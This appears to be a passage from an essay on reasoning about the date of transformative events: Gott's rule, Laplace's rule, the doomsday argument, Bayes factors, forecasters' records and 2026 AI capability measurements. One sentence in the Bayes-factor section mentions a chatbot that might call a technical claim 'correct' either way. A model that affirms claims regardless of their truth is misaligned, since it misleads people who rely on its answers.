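Caves concludes that a scale-free prior is the only justification for Gott's predictions, and that we should use it only where we can't identify any typical duration. Gott says he uses it because he doesn't know the scale, even though there may be one. Monton and Kierland add that Caves is unfair to treat Gott's rule as universal, since Gott tells people to prefer real data when they have them. Monton himself had earlier attacked Gott's argument in Monton and Roush (2001), *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, but he added a note in 2005 saying he now thought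 it mostly right when no other information is available.

The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that biologists who have no data on a species should collect some. Monton and Kierland reply that this isn't always possible, and that people may need an estimate in the meantime. Their reply is fair for a transformative event, since nobody can observe a sample of other civilisations.

However, the geyser example shows only that an older geyser should probably last longer, not that it has a 50% chance of doubling its age, as Gott's formula says. If three-quarters of the geysers stopped with each doubling of age instead of half, they would still have no typical duration, and the 10-year-old geyser would still be likely to outlast the 10-minute-old one. But it would have only a 25% chance of erupting for another 10 years. To get 50%, you have to assume that half the geysers stop with each doubling,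 and the visitor to the park doesn't know that.

A scale-free prior is a reasonable first guess about when a singularity will come for someone who can't say whether it will take decades or millennia. It is much less suitable for someone who has studied how fast computers are improving or what AI systems still can't do. That person has evidence about the timescale, even if the evidence is poor and others interpret it differently.

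### Films, pharaohs and old men

In practice, people don't use one rule for every prediction. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, the psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from a single number. A student might learn that a film had taken $10 million so far, or that a pharaoh had ruled for 11 years, and then guess the film's total earnings or the length of the reign. The researchers compared these guesses with the best predictions calculated from real data, such as the earnings of 5,302 films.

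The best guess of a final total from the amount so far depends on how such totals are distributed. Most men's life spans are fairly close to 75, so 75 is a sensible guess for a man of 18 and also for a man of 51. A few films earn enormous sums while most earn little, so the best guess of a film's total is about one and a half times its earnings so far. For a pharaoh's reign, the best guess is about six and a half more years, however long the pharaoh has already ruled. The middle estimate from Gott's rule is always double the present figure.

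| What is known so far | Best guess for the total | Middle estimate from Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A man is 18 | About 75 | 36 |
| A man is 96 | Slightly over 96 | 192 |
| A film has earned $10 million | About $15 million | $20 million |
| A pharaoh has ruled for 11 years | 17 or 18 years | 22 years |
| A pharaoh has ruled for 23 years | 29 or 30 years | 46 years |

The students' median answers closely matched the best guesses for life spans, poems, terms in Congress, and the earnings and running times of films. They overestimated pharaohs' reigns because they thought a typical reign lasted 30 years, but they still added a roughly constant number of years to the time already elapsed. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people don't apply a single scale-free prior to everything. A later paper, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, suggests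 that much of the accuracy came from combining many people's answers, so one student's guess could be much worse than the group's.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's best guesses also leave out Caves's correction for the greater chance of coming across something long-lasting. Even with good data, then, the answer depends on how the observer came across the thing. The correction hardly matters for life spans, but it can for films. If people are equally likely to hear about a film at any point in its earnings, the correction raises the best guess for the $10 million film from $15 million to about $27 million.

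When the students were told how long a couple had been married and asked to predict the marriage's total length, 52% said "forever", so the median answer wasn't a number that could be analysed. Predictions of transformative events can have the same problem, because someone who thinks an event will probably never happen can't name a date by which it has a 50% chance.

Elapsed time can be evidence for or against an event happening soon. A cake that has been in the oven for 35 minutes is closer to being ready than one that has just gone in. If building superhuman AI is like baking a cake, with a fairly predictable amount of work to do, then 70 years of research make it more likely to arrive soon. If it is like waiting for a film to become a hit, 70 years without success make it less likely to arrive soon. If it is like an atom leaving its excited state, the 70 years make no difference to its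 chances. We can't tell from the 70 years alone which comparison is right.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a related method two centuries before Gott. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance, p, of happening each year, and that before any years have passed you consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaged over all these values, the chance of n years without the event is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m years without it is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more years will pass without the event, so

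chance of the event within m years, after n years without it = m/(n + m + 1)

For the next year alone, this probability is 1/(n + 2). Laplace's rule became notorious partly because he applied it to whether the sun would rise tomorrow, though he recognised that anyone who understood why the sun rises could be far more confident.

Laplace's rule gives a 41% chance of a transformative event in the next 50 years counting from 1956, and 17% counting from the beginning of industry. Gott's formula gives nearly the same results. Using months or days instead of years brings the results even closer, because the extra 1 in Laplace's formula matters less. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) argues that the two formulas are mathematically equivalent, but that Gott's own arguments for his are flawed.

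Laplace's version has the advantage of explicit assumptions. The first is that the chance of the event is the same every year, which might be reasonable for asteroid strikes but not for an invention. The second is that every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the start, so a 90% chance that AI research would transform the world in 1956 was as believable as a 1% chance. In 1957, after one year without success, Laplace's rule would have given a 96% chance of success within the next 50 years.

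We can change the second assumption and keep the rest. Suppose a more cautious forecaster in 1956 gave the event a 1 in 300 chance of happening in the first year. The simplest way to represent this is to treat her as having already seen 298 years without the event before the research began. She would then give it a 14% chance of happening within 50 years. In 2026, after 70 more years without it, she would give it a 12% chance in the next 50, compared with 41% under Laplace's original rule. The two forecasters have seen the same 70 years pass, but they disagree because they started with different beliefs about how hard the problem was.

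## How the same principle can be used to predict an early end

Gott's formula gives a species that has lasted 200,000 years a 0.04% chance of dying out within the next 80. Gott also counted births instead of years, which makes an early end look far more likely. Olum (2000) reports in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that, with about 70 billion people born so far, Gott's 95% range for births still to come is 1.8 billion to 2.7 trillion. At the current birth rate, it would take about 13 years to reach the lower limit and 19,000 to reach the upper one. When Gott counted calendar years, his lower limit was 5,100 years.

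About 11 billion people will be born in the next 80 years if the birth rate stays the same. Gott's formula then gives a 14% chance that humanity ends within that time, or 10% if we use Ord's figure of a hundred billion people so far. Scott Alexander suspected in Astral Codex Ten that an argument of this kind could estimate the chance of an apocalypse in our lifetimes, but he wasn't sure how to do the calculation. Counting births is one way to do it, and it gives a chance hundreds of times higher than counting years does.

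### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of a more general version, now known as the doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković write in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that he never published it. The philosopher John Leslie developed it at length, and Gott found his own version independently.

A person's birth rank is their place in the birth order of all the people who will ever live. For people alive today, it is around 100 billion. Leslie (1999) points out in *Risking human extinction* that about a tenth of all the people born so far are alive now, so our position would be fairly ordinary if humanity ended soon. If people went on to colonise the galaxy, we could easily be among the first 0.001%.

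The calculation works like the one for Gott's two urns. Suppose there are only two equally likely possibilities for how many people will ever live, 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under the self-sampling assumption, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and 1 in 200 trillion if the larger one is. Your actual rank is therefore 1,000 times more probable under the smaller total, which raises that total's probability from 50% to 99.9%. If you had initially given it only a 1% chance, its probability would rise to 91%.

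MacAskill's settled galaxy would hold a trillion trillion people. A rank of 100 billion is five trillion times less probable with that total than with a total of 200 billion. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott concluded that we are unlikely to colonise the galaxy.

Copernican is an odd name for this reasoning, because the total number of people that best fits your birth rank is the one that makes you the last person ever born, which is not an ordinary position. The probability of having your rank is one divided by the total, so it is highest when the total is as small as possible. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) argues that the Bayesian version works only because a larger population makes each particular rank less probable, and that it has nothing to do with whether the beginning, middle or end of history is special.

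### An early end may still be centuries away

Even the smaller total in the example, 200 billion people, would put the end beyond the lifetime of anyone alive today. If 100 billion people have been born and 140 million more are born each year, humanity will take about 700 years to reach that total.

To assess a lifetime prediction, we need to add a third possibility, that humanity ends within 80 years, after about 111 billion births in total. Suppose we give it a 1% chance and divide the rest equally between the other two.

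| When humanity ends | People who ever live | Probability before considering birth rank | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 80 years | 111 billion | 1% | 3.5% |
| In about 700 years | 200 billion | 49.5% | 96.4% |
| Much later | 200 trillion | 49.5% | 0.1% |

The doomsday argument makes the enormous future very unlikely, but most of that probability moves to an end in 700 years. If you leave out the middle row and give its 49.5% to the enormous future, the chance of an end within 80 years rises from 1% to 95%. The same birth rank can therefore make a near end slightly more likely or very likely, depending on which other futures you consider. Olum thinks a sensible estimate does have a gap in the middle, because people will either destroy themselves fairly soon or spread through the galaxy and become hard to kill. Anyone who agrees with him has more reason to worry about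 a near end, unless the doomsday argument is flawed.

### Counting your existence as evidence

Olum thinks the mistake is to use your birth rank as evidence while ignoring that you were born at all. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they predict. The philosopher Dennis Dieks was the first to use this idea against the doomsday argument.

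In the two-hypothesis example, 200 trillion people provide 1,000 times as many chances for you to exist as 200 billion do. Before you consider your rank, your existence therefore changes the even odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of the larger total. Your rank then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, so

final odds = 1 × (200 billion / 200 trillion) × (200 trillion / 200 billion) = 1

The probability of the smaller total returns to its starting value of 50%. The cancellation is exact for any two totals that are both large enough to include you. In the three-row table, it would bring the chance of an end within 80 years back to 1%.

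Caves's objection to Gott has the same form. A visitor is more likely to walk into a long-running show than a short one, and this cancels what she learns from finding that the show is only in its fifth week. But the short and long shows all exist in the same city, while at most one of the two possible human populations will ever exist. Whether the cancellation works for humanity depends on whether we should treat people who might have existed like people who do.

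Olum supports treating them alike with a thought experiment. God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would say the coin almost certainly landed heads, while Olum would say the chance of heads is 50%.

Olum compares this with an experimenter who fills the rooms at random from a large pool of volunteers. If you are a volunteer, being chosen is evidence for tails, because the experimenter needs many more people if the coin lands tails. To get Leslie and Bostrom's answer, she would have to guarantee you a place however the coin landed. Olum argues that she couldn't give everyone that guarantee, since only ten people get a room if it lands heads. He is right that the guarantee makes you special, but his alternative is questionable too, because there is no pool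 of unborn people waiting for someone to create them.

Olum's stronger case against the doomsday argument concerns its effects on other predictions. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage the Earth without killing everyone. We firmly commit to colonising space if it explodes, so that a thousand times as many people will eventually live. By the doomsday argument, our low birth rank then divides the odds of an explosion by 1,000, and its probability falls from 90% to about 0.9%. The same calculation applies if any explosion happened years ago and its light hasn't reached us, even though our plan can't affect whether the star exploded.

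### The presumptuous philosopher

The self-indication assumption has its own absurd consequences. In a case devised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, physicists in 2100 have two equally plausible theories of the universe. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. Since we exist, he says, the second theory is a trillion times more likely to be true.

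Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally likely, but suggests that they might not, because we could give a theory a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. Bostrom and Ćirković reply with an example in which two theories describe universes of the same size but with different densities of observers. The philosopher bets $10,000 against the physicists' $1,000 and loses when an experiment favors the theory with fewer observers. The experiment had only a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, but he finds that far easier to believe than the theory, so he bets again.

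Bostrom and Ćirković reject both the self-indication assumption and the doomsday argument. They think your reference class can depend on what you know at a particular moment, so you don't have to treat yourself as a random member of all humanity. This avoids both absurd results, but you then have to choose the reference class case by case, and the doomsday argument becomes inconclusive rather than wrong.

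In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) avoids random draws. If you learn from your birth rank only that at least 100 billion people will live, both totals in the example fit equally well and your prior stays the same. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) object that this method leads to another version of the presumptuous philosopher problem. Someone who started with no idea how common life is could conclude from her own existence alone, with 99.9% confidence, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

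Brewer and colleagues instead multiply the chance that someone exactly like you exists by the chance that you would pick that person at random from all observers. In a universe with more observers, the first chance rises and the second falls. They cancel, so the philosopher has no reason to favor that universe. But there is only one 100-billionth human, however many come later, so the first chance stays the same as the total number of humans grows. The second still falls, so the doomsday argument still holds.

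They call the resulting penalty on large populations mild, although it is a factor of 1,000 in the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion people. They also show that the prediction depends on who is counted. If you count every member of the genus *Homo*, including extinct species, your birth rank is higher and the forecast is more optimistic, but it then applies to the whole genus rather than our species.

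### Leslie's shooting room

Leslie also devised a case in which most people die although each of them faced only a small risk. *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (Bartha and Hitchcock, 1999) describes it as a game. An executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. If he rolls a double six, which has a 1 in 36 chance, he kills everyone in the room. Otherwise they leave safely, and he calls in nine new people, then ninety, then 900, and so on until he rolls a double six.

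If the game ends in the third round, 90 of the 100 people who have entered die. If it ends in the fourth, 900 of 1,000 do. The share who die is 100% if the game ends in the first round and 90% if it ends in any later round. Yet each person who entered had only a 1 in 36 chance of dying.

The groups can also be generations, each nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined and each with a 1 in 36 chance of being the last. If everyone in history predicted that the world would end in their lifetime, at least 90% of them would be right, but every prediction made before the final generation would have failed. A historian in that world could compile a long list of failed prophecies, just like ours, but couldn't infer from it how many people would turn out to be right.

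Real populations have grown far more slowly, so the share would be much smaller. By Alexander's count, it would be 7% if the world ended tomorrow.

It doesn't follow that someone in the room should expect to die. Bartha and Hitchcock imagine a player called George, whose mother, Tracy, hears that the game is over but not whether he survived. They prove that with any ordinary probabilities, George's risk is still 1 in 36. Tracy might reason that George probably died because 90% of the players did, but this assumes he was equally likely to hold any place in an endless queue. Ordinary probabilities don't allow this, because an equal chance for each of infinitely many places adds up to either zero or infinity, not one. Bartha and Hitchcock can make Tracy's 90% work only by using infinitely small probabilities.

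The paradox disappears when the population is limited. Suppose only 100 people are available, so the game must stop after three rounds. In about 92% of games, the executioner never rolls a double six and nobody dies. In the other 8%, at least 90% of the players die, but over many games, 1 in 36 of all players dies. The human population can't grow without limit either, and its growth has been slowing since the 1960s. The shooting room therefore answers the objection that a correct prediction of the end would be too great a coincidence, but it is not a reason to predict the end.

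### What birth rank implies about a transformation people survive

Whether the Copernican principle counts against a near event depends on whether we measure our place in history by calendar years or by birth rank, and on what the event does to the population. If the event is equally likely in any of 300,000 calendar years, it is very unlikely to fall within a given lifetime, whether or not it kills everyone. Reasoning from birth rank can raise our estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct soon, but only if we accept the self-sampling assumption without the self-indication assumption.

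If people survive a transformation, birth rank gives no direct evidence about its date. Suppose 200 billion people will live in total, and a singularity will come in either 2050 or 2500. Your chance of being the 100-billionth person is the same in both cases, so your rank doesn't favour either date. If the singularity would lead to a galaxy of a trillion trillion people, the doomsday argument counts heavily against it, but equally so whether the date is 2050 or 2500.

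If machines replaced us, the prediction would depend on whether they belong in our reference class. Olum raises the same problem with chimpanzees. Suppose God creates ten humans if a coin lands heads, and the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. On Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning, one of the humans should be nearly certain of heads if chimpanzees count as observers, but should give it only a 50% chance if they don't. Similarly, a future with trillions of thinking machines would make our birth rank surprising if the machines count, but would be an early end to the human population if they don't.

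deBoer's presumption applies to singularities and apocalypses alike. Someone who accepted the doomsday argument could consistently worry more than deBoer about extinction this century and still doubt, more than Alexander does, that a singularity will fill the galaxy with people.

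## How much evidence it takes to overcome a low starting probability

deBoer's figures imply a starting probability of about 1 in 3,000 for a transformative event in any given century, while Scott Alexander starts from about 30% for one in his lifetime. Neither thinks anyone should stop there. deBoer would change his mind for extraordinary evidence, and Alexander thinks ordinary evidence is often enough. How far a piece of evidence should move you depends largely on how often you would have seen it even if the claim were false.

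### Shuffled cards

Suppose a friend shuffles a pack of cards and deals all 52 face up. The chance of that exact order was about 1 in 10^68, but you have no trouble believing you are looking at it. Now suppose she deals every club from two to ace, then every diamond, and so on through the pack. A fair shuffle was just as likely to produce this order as the first, but you would suspect that she hadn't shuffled.

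MacAskill uses the two deals to distinguish claims that are merely improbable from claims that are also "fishy". A claim is fishy when what you saw has another explanation that isn't wildly improbable. If even one friend in a million forgets to shuffle a new pack, an unshuffled pack explains the perfect order far better than luck does.

MacAskill thinks the hinge of history claim is fishy. Someone who concludes that they are among the most influential people who will ever live has either reasoned well and found something astonishing or made a mistake, and mistakes are common. He suggests two likely sources of error. We see the events around us more vividly than past or future ones, and people who want the world to take extinction more seriously, as he does, have a motive to overstate the danger.

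His example of the first mistake is Li Si, an adviser to the king of Qin in the third century BC, who urged the king to conquer the rival Chinese states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si's practical judgement was sound, since Qin conquered the other states by 221 BC, within his lifetime. But he couldn't have known how that moment compared with the thousands of years to come. A person can be right that a great event is near without having good grounds to rank it above all others.

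### What a Bayes factor of ten million means

The *Bayes factor* is the number of times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

Bayes factor = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

odds afterwards = odds before × Bayes factor

A footnote in MacAskill's paper defines the Bayes factor differently, as the probability that the claim is true given the evidence divided by the probability that it is false given the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds, which also depend on the prior. By that definition, anyone who ended up at 1 in 10 would have a Bayes factor of 1/9, whether they had started at 1 in 100 million or at 9%. His calculation uses the correct definition, so the error doesn't affect it.

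Raising MacAskill's more generous prior of 1 in 100 million to a probability of 1 in 10 means raising the odds from 1:99,999,999 to 1:9. This takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million, which he rounds to 10 million. He says that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. He sees no reason to give informal arguments about the future much more weight than such a trial, let alone three million times as much.

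That last comparison makes the gap look wider than it is, because the factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would give a combined factor of about 14 million. The hard part is finding independent evidence. Fifteen essays by people who have read one another's work are not independent, so their factors can't simply be multiplied.

Fishiness limits how strong the evidence can be. No probability is greater than 1, so a Bayes factor can't be greater than one divided by the chance of seeing the evidence when the claim is false. Suppose thoughtful people in one out of every 20 ordinary centuries would find an equally persuasive case that their own century was the decisive one. Such a case then gives a factor of at most 20, which raises a probability of 1 in 100 million to only 1 in 5 million. To get a factor of 11 million from a single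 argument, you would need to be sure that fewer than one ordinary century in 11 million would produce an argument that good.

But the amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. Mogensen showed that a modest chance of early extinction greatly raises MacAskill's prior, and predicting a transformative event within one's lifetime doesn't require anyone to be among the most influential people in history.

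| Starting probability | Claim | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Bayes factor needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | We are among the million most influential of a hundred trillion people | 11 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 77,000 | We are among the million most influential, with a 10% chance that the present generation is the last | 8,600 | 77,000 |
| 1 in 3,000 | A transformative event falls in a given century, on deBoer's calendar | 330 | 3,000 |
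| 1 in 100 | Any event with a 1% starting chance | 11 | 99 |
| 1 in 5 | Another great economic change comes in our lifetime, by Alexander's method counted from just before farming | Already above 10% | 4 |

### The Hollywood sign

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that prior probabilities are "easy-come, easy-go". In his example of the baby in the maternity ward, raising the probability of having been born in Los Angeles from 0.05% to 99% takes a Bayes factor of about 200,000. Seeing the Hollywood sign outside provides that factor if one Los Angeles ward in 100 has a view of it and no more than one ward in 20 million elsewhere has a view of a convincing copy.

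Evidence this strong is common in everyday life. Mark Xu points out that the prior odds of a stranger being named Mark Xu are at best one in a million. After he introduces himself, most people would happily bet at 20 to 1 that this is the name on his driving licence. His introduction therefore has a Bayes factor of about 20 million, nearly twice what MacAskill's example requires.

*Weak Evidence is Common*, a response to Xu, limits the point to questions, such as those about names and capital cities, where the priors are tiny and the sources are mostly honest. Asking a chatbot whether a complicated technical claim is correct tells you little, because it might well answer "correct" either way. The response also supposes that 12% of people are not overconfident. You would then need a Bayes factor of about 7 to reach even odds that a particular person is in that group, and you couldn't get it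 just by asking them.

Whether Alexander or MacAskill is right depends on how common false alarms are. Hardly anyone with another name would introduce himself as Mark Xu, so Alexander is right about that case. But a great many people in ordinary times have sincerely believed that their own time was the decisive one, so MacAskill is right about that belief.

The baby is already in Los Angeles when she sees the sign, but forecasters have to judge an event that hasn't happened. They can sometimes get strong evidence before it does. Anyone who knew that a nuclear reactor had run in Chicago in December 1942 had good reason to expect atomic bombs within a few years, even if they would have thought them very improbable in 1930. The reactor was good evidence because, unlike enthusiasm, it showed that a chain reaction worked.

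Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that the first superhuman AI might determine the entire future. MacAskill reasons that if their theory is true, people alive around that time are among the most influential ever, so anyone who can't believe this hinge claim has to reject the theory. The logic is valid, but it also works in reverse, because strong evidence that somebody was about to build such a machine, and that it would have that power, would also be strong evidence for the hinge claim. Whether to reject a specific theory like this one or accept the hinge claim therefore depends on the evidence for the theory.

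### A prophet and an instrument

Suppose a volcano erupts in 1% of years, so that in 10,000 years there are 100 years with an eruption and 9,900 without. A prophet predicts an eruption at the start of 90% of the years that have one and 60% of the years that don't. An instrument detects swelling in the ground before 90% of eruptions, but also in 5% of years without one.

| Warning | Eruption years with the warning | Quiet years with the warning | Chance of an eruption after the warning | Bayes factor |
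|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prophet's announcement | 90 | 5,940 | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Swelling on the instrument | 90 | 495 | 15% | 18 |

The prophet and the instrument are equally good at catching eruptions, but the instrument is more useful because it gives far fewer false alarms. An eruption is still unlikely after the instrument detects swelling, because quiet years are so much more common than eruptions. If both give a warning, and the prophet's mistakes are independent of the instrument's, the factors multiply to 27 and the chance of an eruption rises to 21%. A second prophet who only repeats the first one's prediction adds no evidence.

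After many failures, the villagers may decide that the prophet announces an eruption in 90% of quiet years, the same rate as in years when one is coming. His Bayes factor then falls to 1, and his announcements, like the yearly calls from the man who thinks he has pneumonia, no longer change the chance. They would lower it only if he were less likely to make them when an eruption was coming than in a quiet year.

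If the villagers don't know how often the volcano erupts, quiet years can lower their estimate of the chance of an eruption, as with Laplace's rule. But each quiet year counts only once, no matter how many prophets predicted an eruption that year. Similarly, the failures of Miller and Camping are a good reason to ignore the next person who calculates a date from the Book of Daniel, but they don't make nuclear war or a pandemic less likely.

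### What a forecaster's record is worth

We can estimate how often modern futurists raise false alarms from their track records. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu checked the list as it stood when Diamandis wrote and found that 7% were accurate. By Luu's count, the physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time, the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, the programmer Steve Yegge 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%.

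The futurists tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential progress, to every subject, and rarely studied their own mistakes. The more accurate predictors usually knew their subjects in depth and had learned from past errors. But Luu admits choosing the accurate predictors from memory, which could have biased the comparison towards people who fit the explanation.

A hit rate also isn't a Bayes factor, because it doesn't account for how likely the predictions already were. Caplan did so well mostly by making very cautious predictions and betting against other people's rash ones, so in many cases a well-informed reader would have expected him to win anyway. A futurist who is right only 7% of the time is still informative if his predictions are bold enough. If each prediction had a 1% chance of coming true before he made it, his endorsement multiplied the odds by about seven, but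 if each had a 10% chance, his endorsement was a reason to think it less likely. Luu's percentages are reason enough not to take these futurists at their word, but they aren't enough to work out exactly how much to discount their predictions.

### "Not in my lifetime"

People who deny that something will happen can be just as wrong. In 1901, after a disappointing season of gliding, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking moonshine. The first nuclear reactor ran in Chicago nine years later. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go. A computer beat one of the world's best players in 2016.

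Wright and Rutherford knew their subjects as well as anyone alive, so expertise doesn't prevent this mistake. Rutherford died in 1937, and he would have been right if he had said only that nuclear power wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. But famous failed denials have the same selection problem as failed prophecies, because people rarely list the many who correctly doubted that we would all have flying cars by 2000.

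Rodney Brooks's predictions avoid that problem because he published them in advance and has marked them every year since. He gave most of them a date before which the event would not happen, a date by which it would, or both. His "not in my lifetime" label has a cut-off of 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Brooks (2019) also said he would use separate colours to mark predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

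The sceptic has done well by his own scoring. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that he had been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic in 2018. For example, he had said that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. He also keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that he attributes to major executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

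He marks some of his predictions generously. In 2018 he wrote that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. But language models are a form of deep learning, as he makes clear when he explains how they work.

Brooks's treatment of driverless taxis is harder to defend. He had predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he wrote that a service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early by his count, but he didn't mark his prediction wrong, because people help the cars remotely. Eighteen months later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he accepted remote help for a different prediction,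 about taxis in 50 cities, which was in no danger of failing. If he applied the looser standard to both, his best defence of the 2032 date would be that the cars still don't always stop where the passenger wants.

A prediction that something won't happen before a given year is also fairly safe, because it is correct whether the event comes later or never. Most of Brooks's boldest denials are still untested. He has already declared one "not in my lifetime" prediction correct, about a high-speed tube train called the Hyperloop, after the last company working on it closed. Five others are still open, including his claim that no robot before 2050 will understand its own existence as a six-year-old understands other people.

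The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes shorter-range denials. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, he says that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct, again by his own count, and that artificial general intelligence won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. If the chance of it arriving in any one year were 5%, someone who denied it every year would usually be right for more than a decade, and would give no warning of the year it came. A sceptic's record therefore needs the same scrutiny as a prophet's, and judging it requires an estimate of how often he would have said no if the event had been near.

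### Advanced AI in 2026

When MacAskill revised his paper in 2022, he could fairly object that the arguments for a decisive near future were informal and mostly didn't rely on data or extrapolated trends, but that objection no longer applies to the arguments about AI.

Forecasts by the leaders of AI laboratories are still testimony. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026) reports that Jack Clark gave roughly a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI would build its own successor without human involvement. Clark can see results that outsiders can't, so his forecast is some evidence. But his company raises money from investors who expect fast progress, and people in his position would probably make similar forecasts in many cases where progress was about to slow. His forecast is therefore closer in strength to the prophet's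 announcement than to a reading from the instrument on the slope.

METR's *time horizon* is more like the instrument. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI systems, and estimates the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the newest results show that the systems have improved but not by how much.

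Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and its earlier figures. This is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of the previous two years. Someone who already expected the trend to continue has learned little from the new score, but someone who expected progress to have stalled by now should change their mind.

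Neither measurement depends on anyone's hopes about the date, but the two aren't independent of each other. Both test the same companies' models, largely on tasks that a computer can set and mark. If such tasks leave out what makes real jobs difficult, neither measurement will capture it.

There is some evidence that they do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and AI systems have improved since. Brooks's evidence concerns physical work. He has yet to see a reliable demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person out of bed or onto a toilet. This is strong evidence against an early date for machines that can do every job, but hardly any evidence against an early date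 for machines that can do AI research.

Forecasters who know about these measurements still disagree widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Marcus rules out general intelligence by then, and in the spring the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 2050. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, and much of the rest probably comes from disagreement about how often rapid progress on tests would occur without a transformation following, as happened when computers mastered chess and Go and most people's lives went on as before.

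The cautious forecaster who started counting in 1956 had a 12% chance of a transformative event in the next 50 years. If rapid progress on tests is three times as probable when the event is that near as when it isn't, her 12% becomes 29%. If it is 18 times as probable, the same factor as for the swelling volcano, her 12% becomes 71%. If she counts METR's and Epoch's results as two independent signs with a factor of 3 each, she gets 55%, but if the second mostly repeats the first, she should stay close to 29%. Nobody can measure the right factor directly, because there is no set of comparable cases in which AI improved this fast and a transformative event then did or didn't follow.

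### Judging a lifetime prediction step by step

Ines, who is 45 and expects to die in 2066, reads a prediction that AI will transform the world while she is alive. She can check it in five steps.

1. **State the event.** She needs a version that a believer and a sceptic would mark the same way, or she will end up arguing about what counts as driverless. She chooses a doubling of the world economy within four years, at some time before 2066.
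2. **Choose a clock and defend it.** She counts years of AI research, because people have to invent the machines first. Her reason should be one she would also accept if it made the event look less likely.
3. **Set a starting probability.** If she treats the economic doubling as what success in AI research would look like, Laplace's rule counted from 1956 gives her 36% for the next 40 years. The cautious forecaster's version gives 10%. She keeps both.
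4. **Discount the testimony.** She asks how often laboratory leaders would make the same forecasts if the event were not near, and settles on a Bayes factor of 1.5 for all of them together, since they read the same results and talk to one another. Her 10% becomes 14%, and her 36% becomes 46%. She would discount a confident sceptic in the same way.
5. **Update on the measurements.** She gives the time horizons and the index a single factor of 3 between them, after allowing for the failed research papers. Her final figures are 33% and 72%.

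The range is wide. The choice between the two starting probabilities changes her answer by almost 40 percentage points, while ignoring the laboratory leaders altogether would lower her answers by only 8 or 9. She would therefore learn more from studying how hard the problem looked in 1956 than from reading another forecast.
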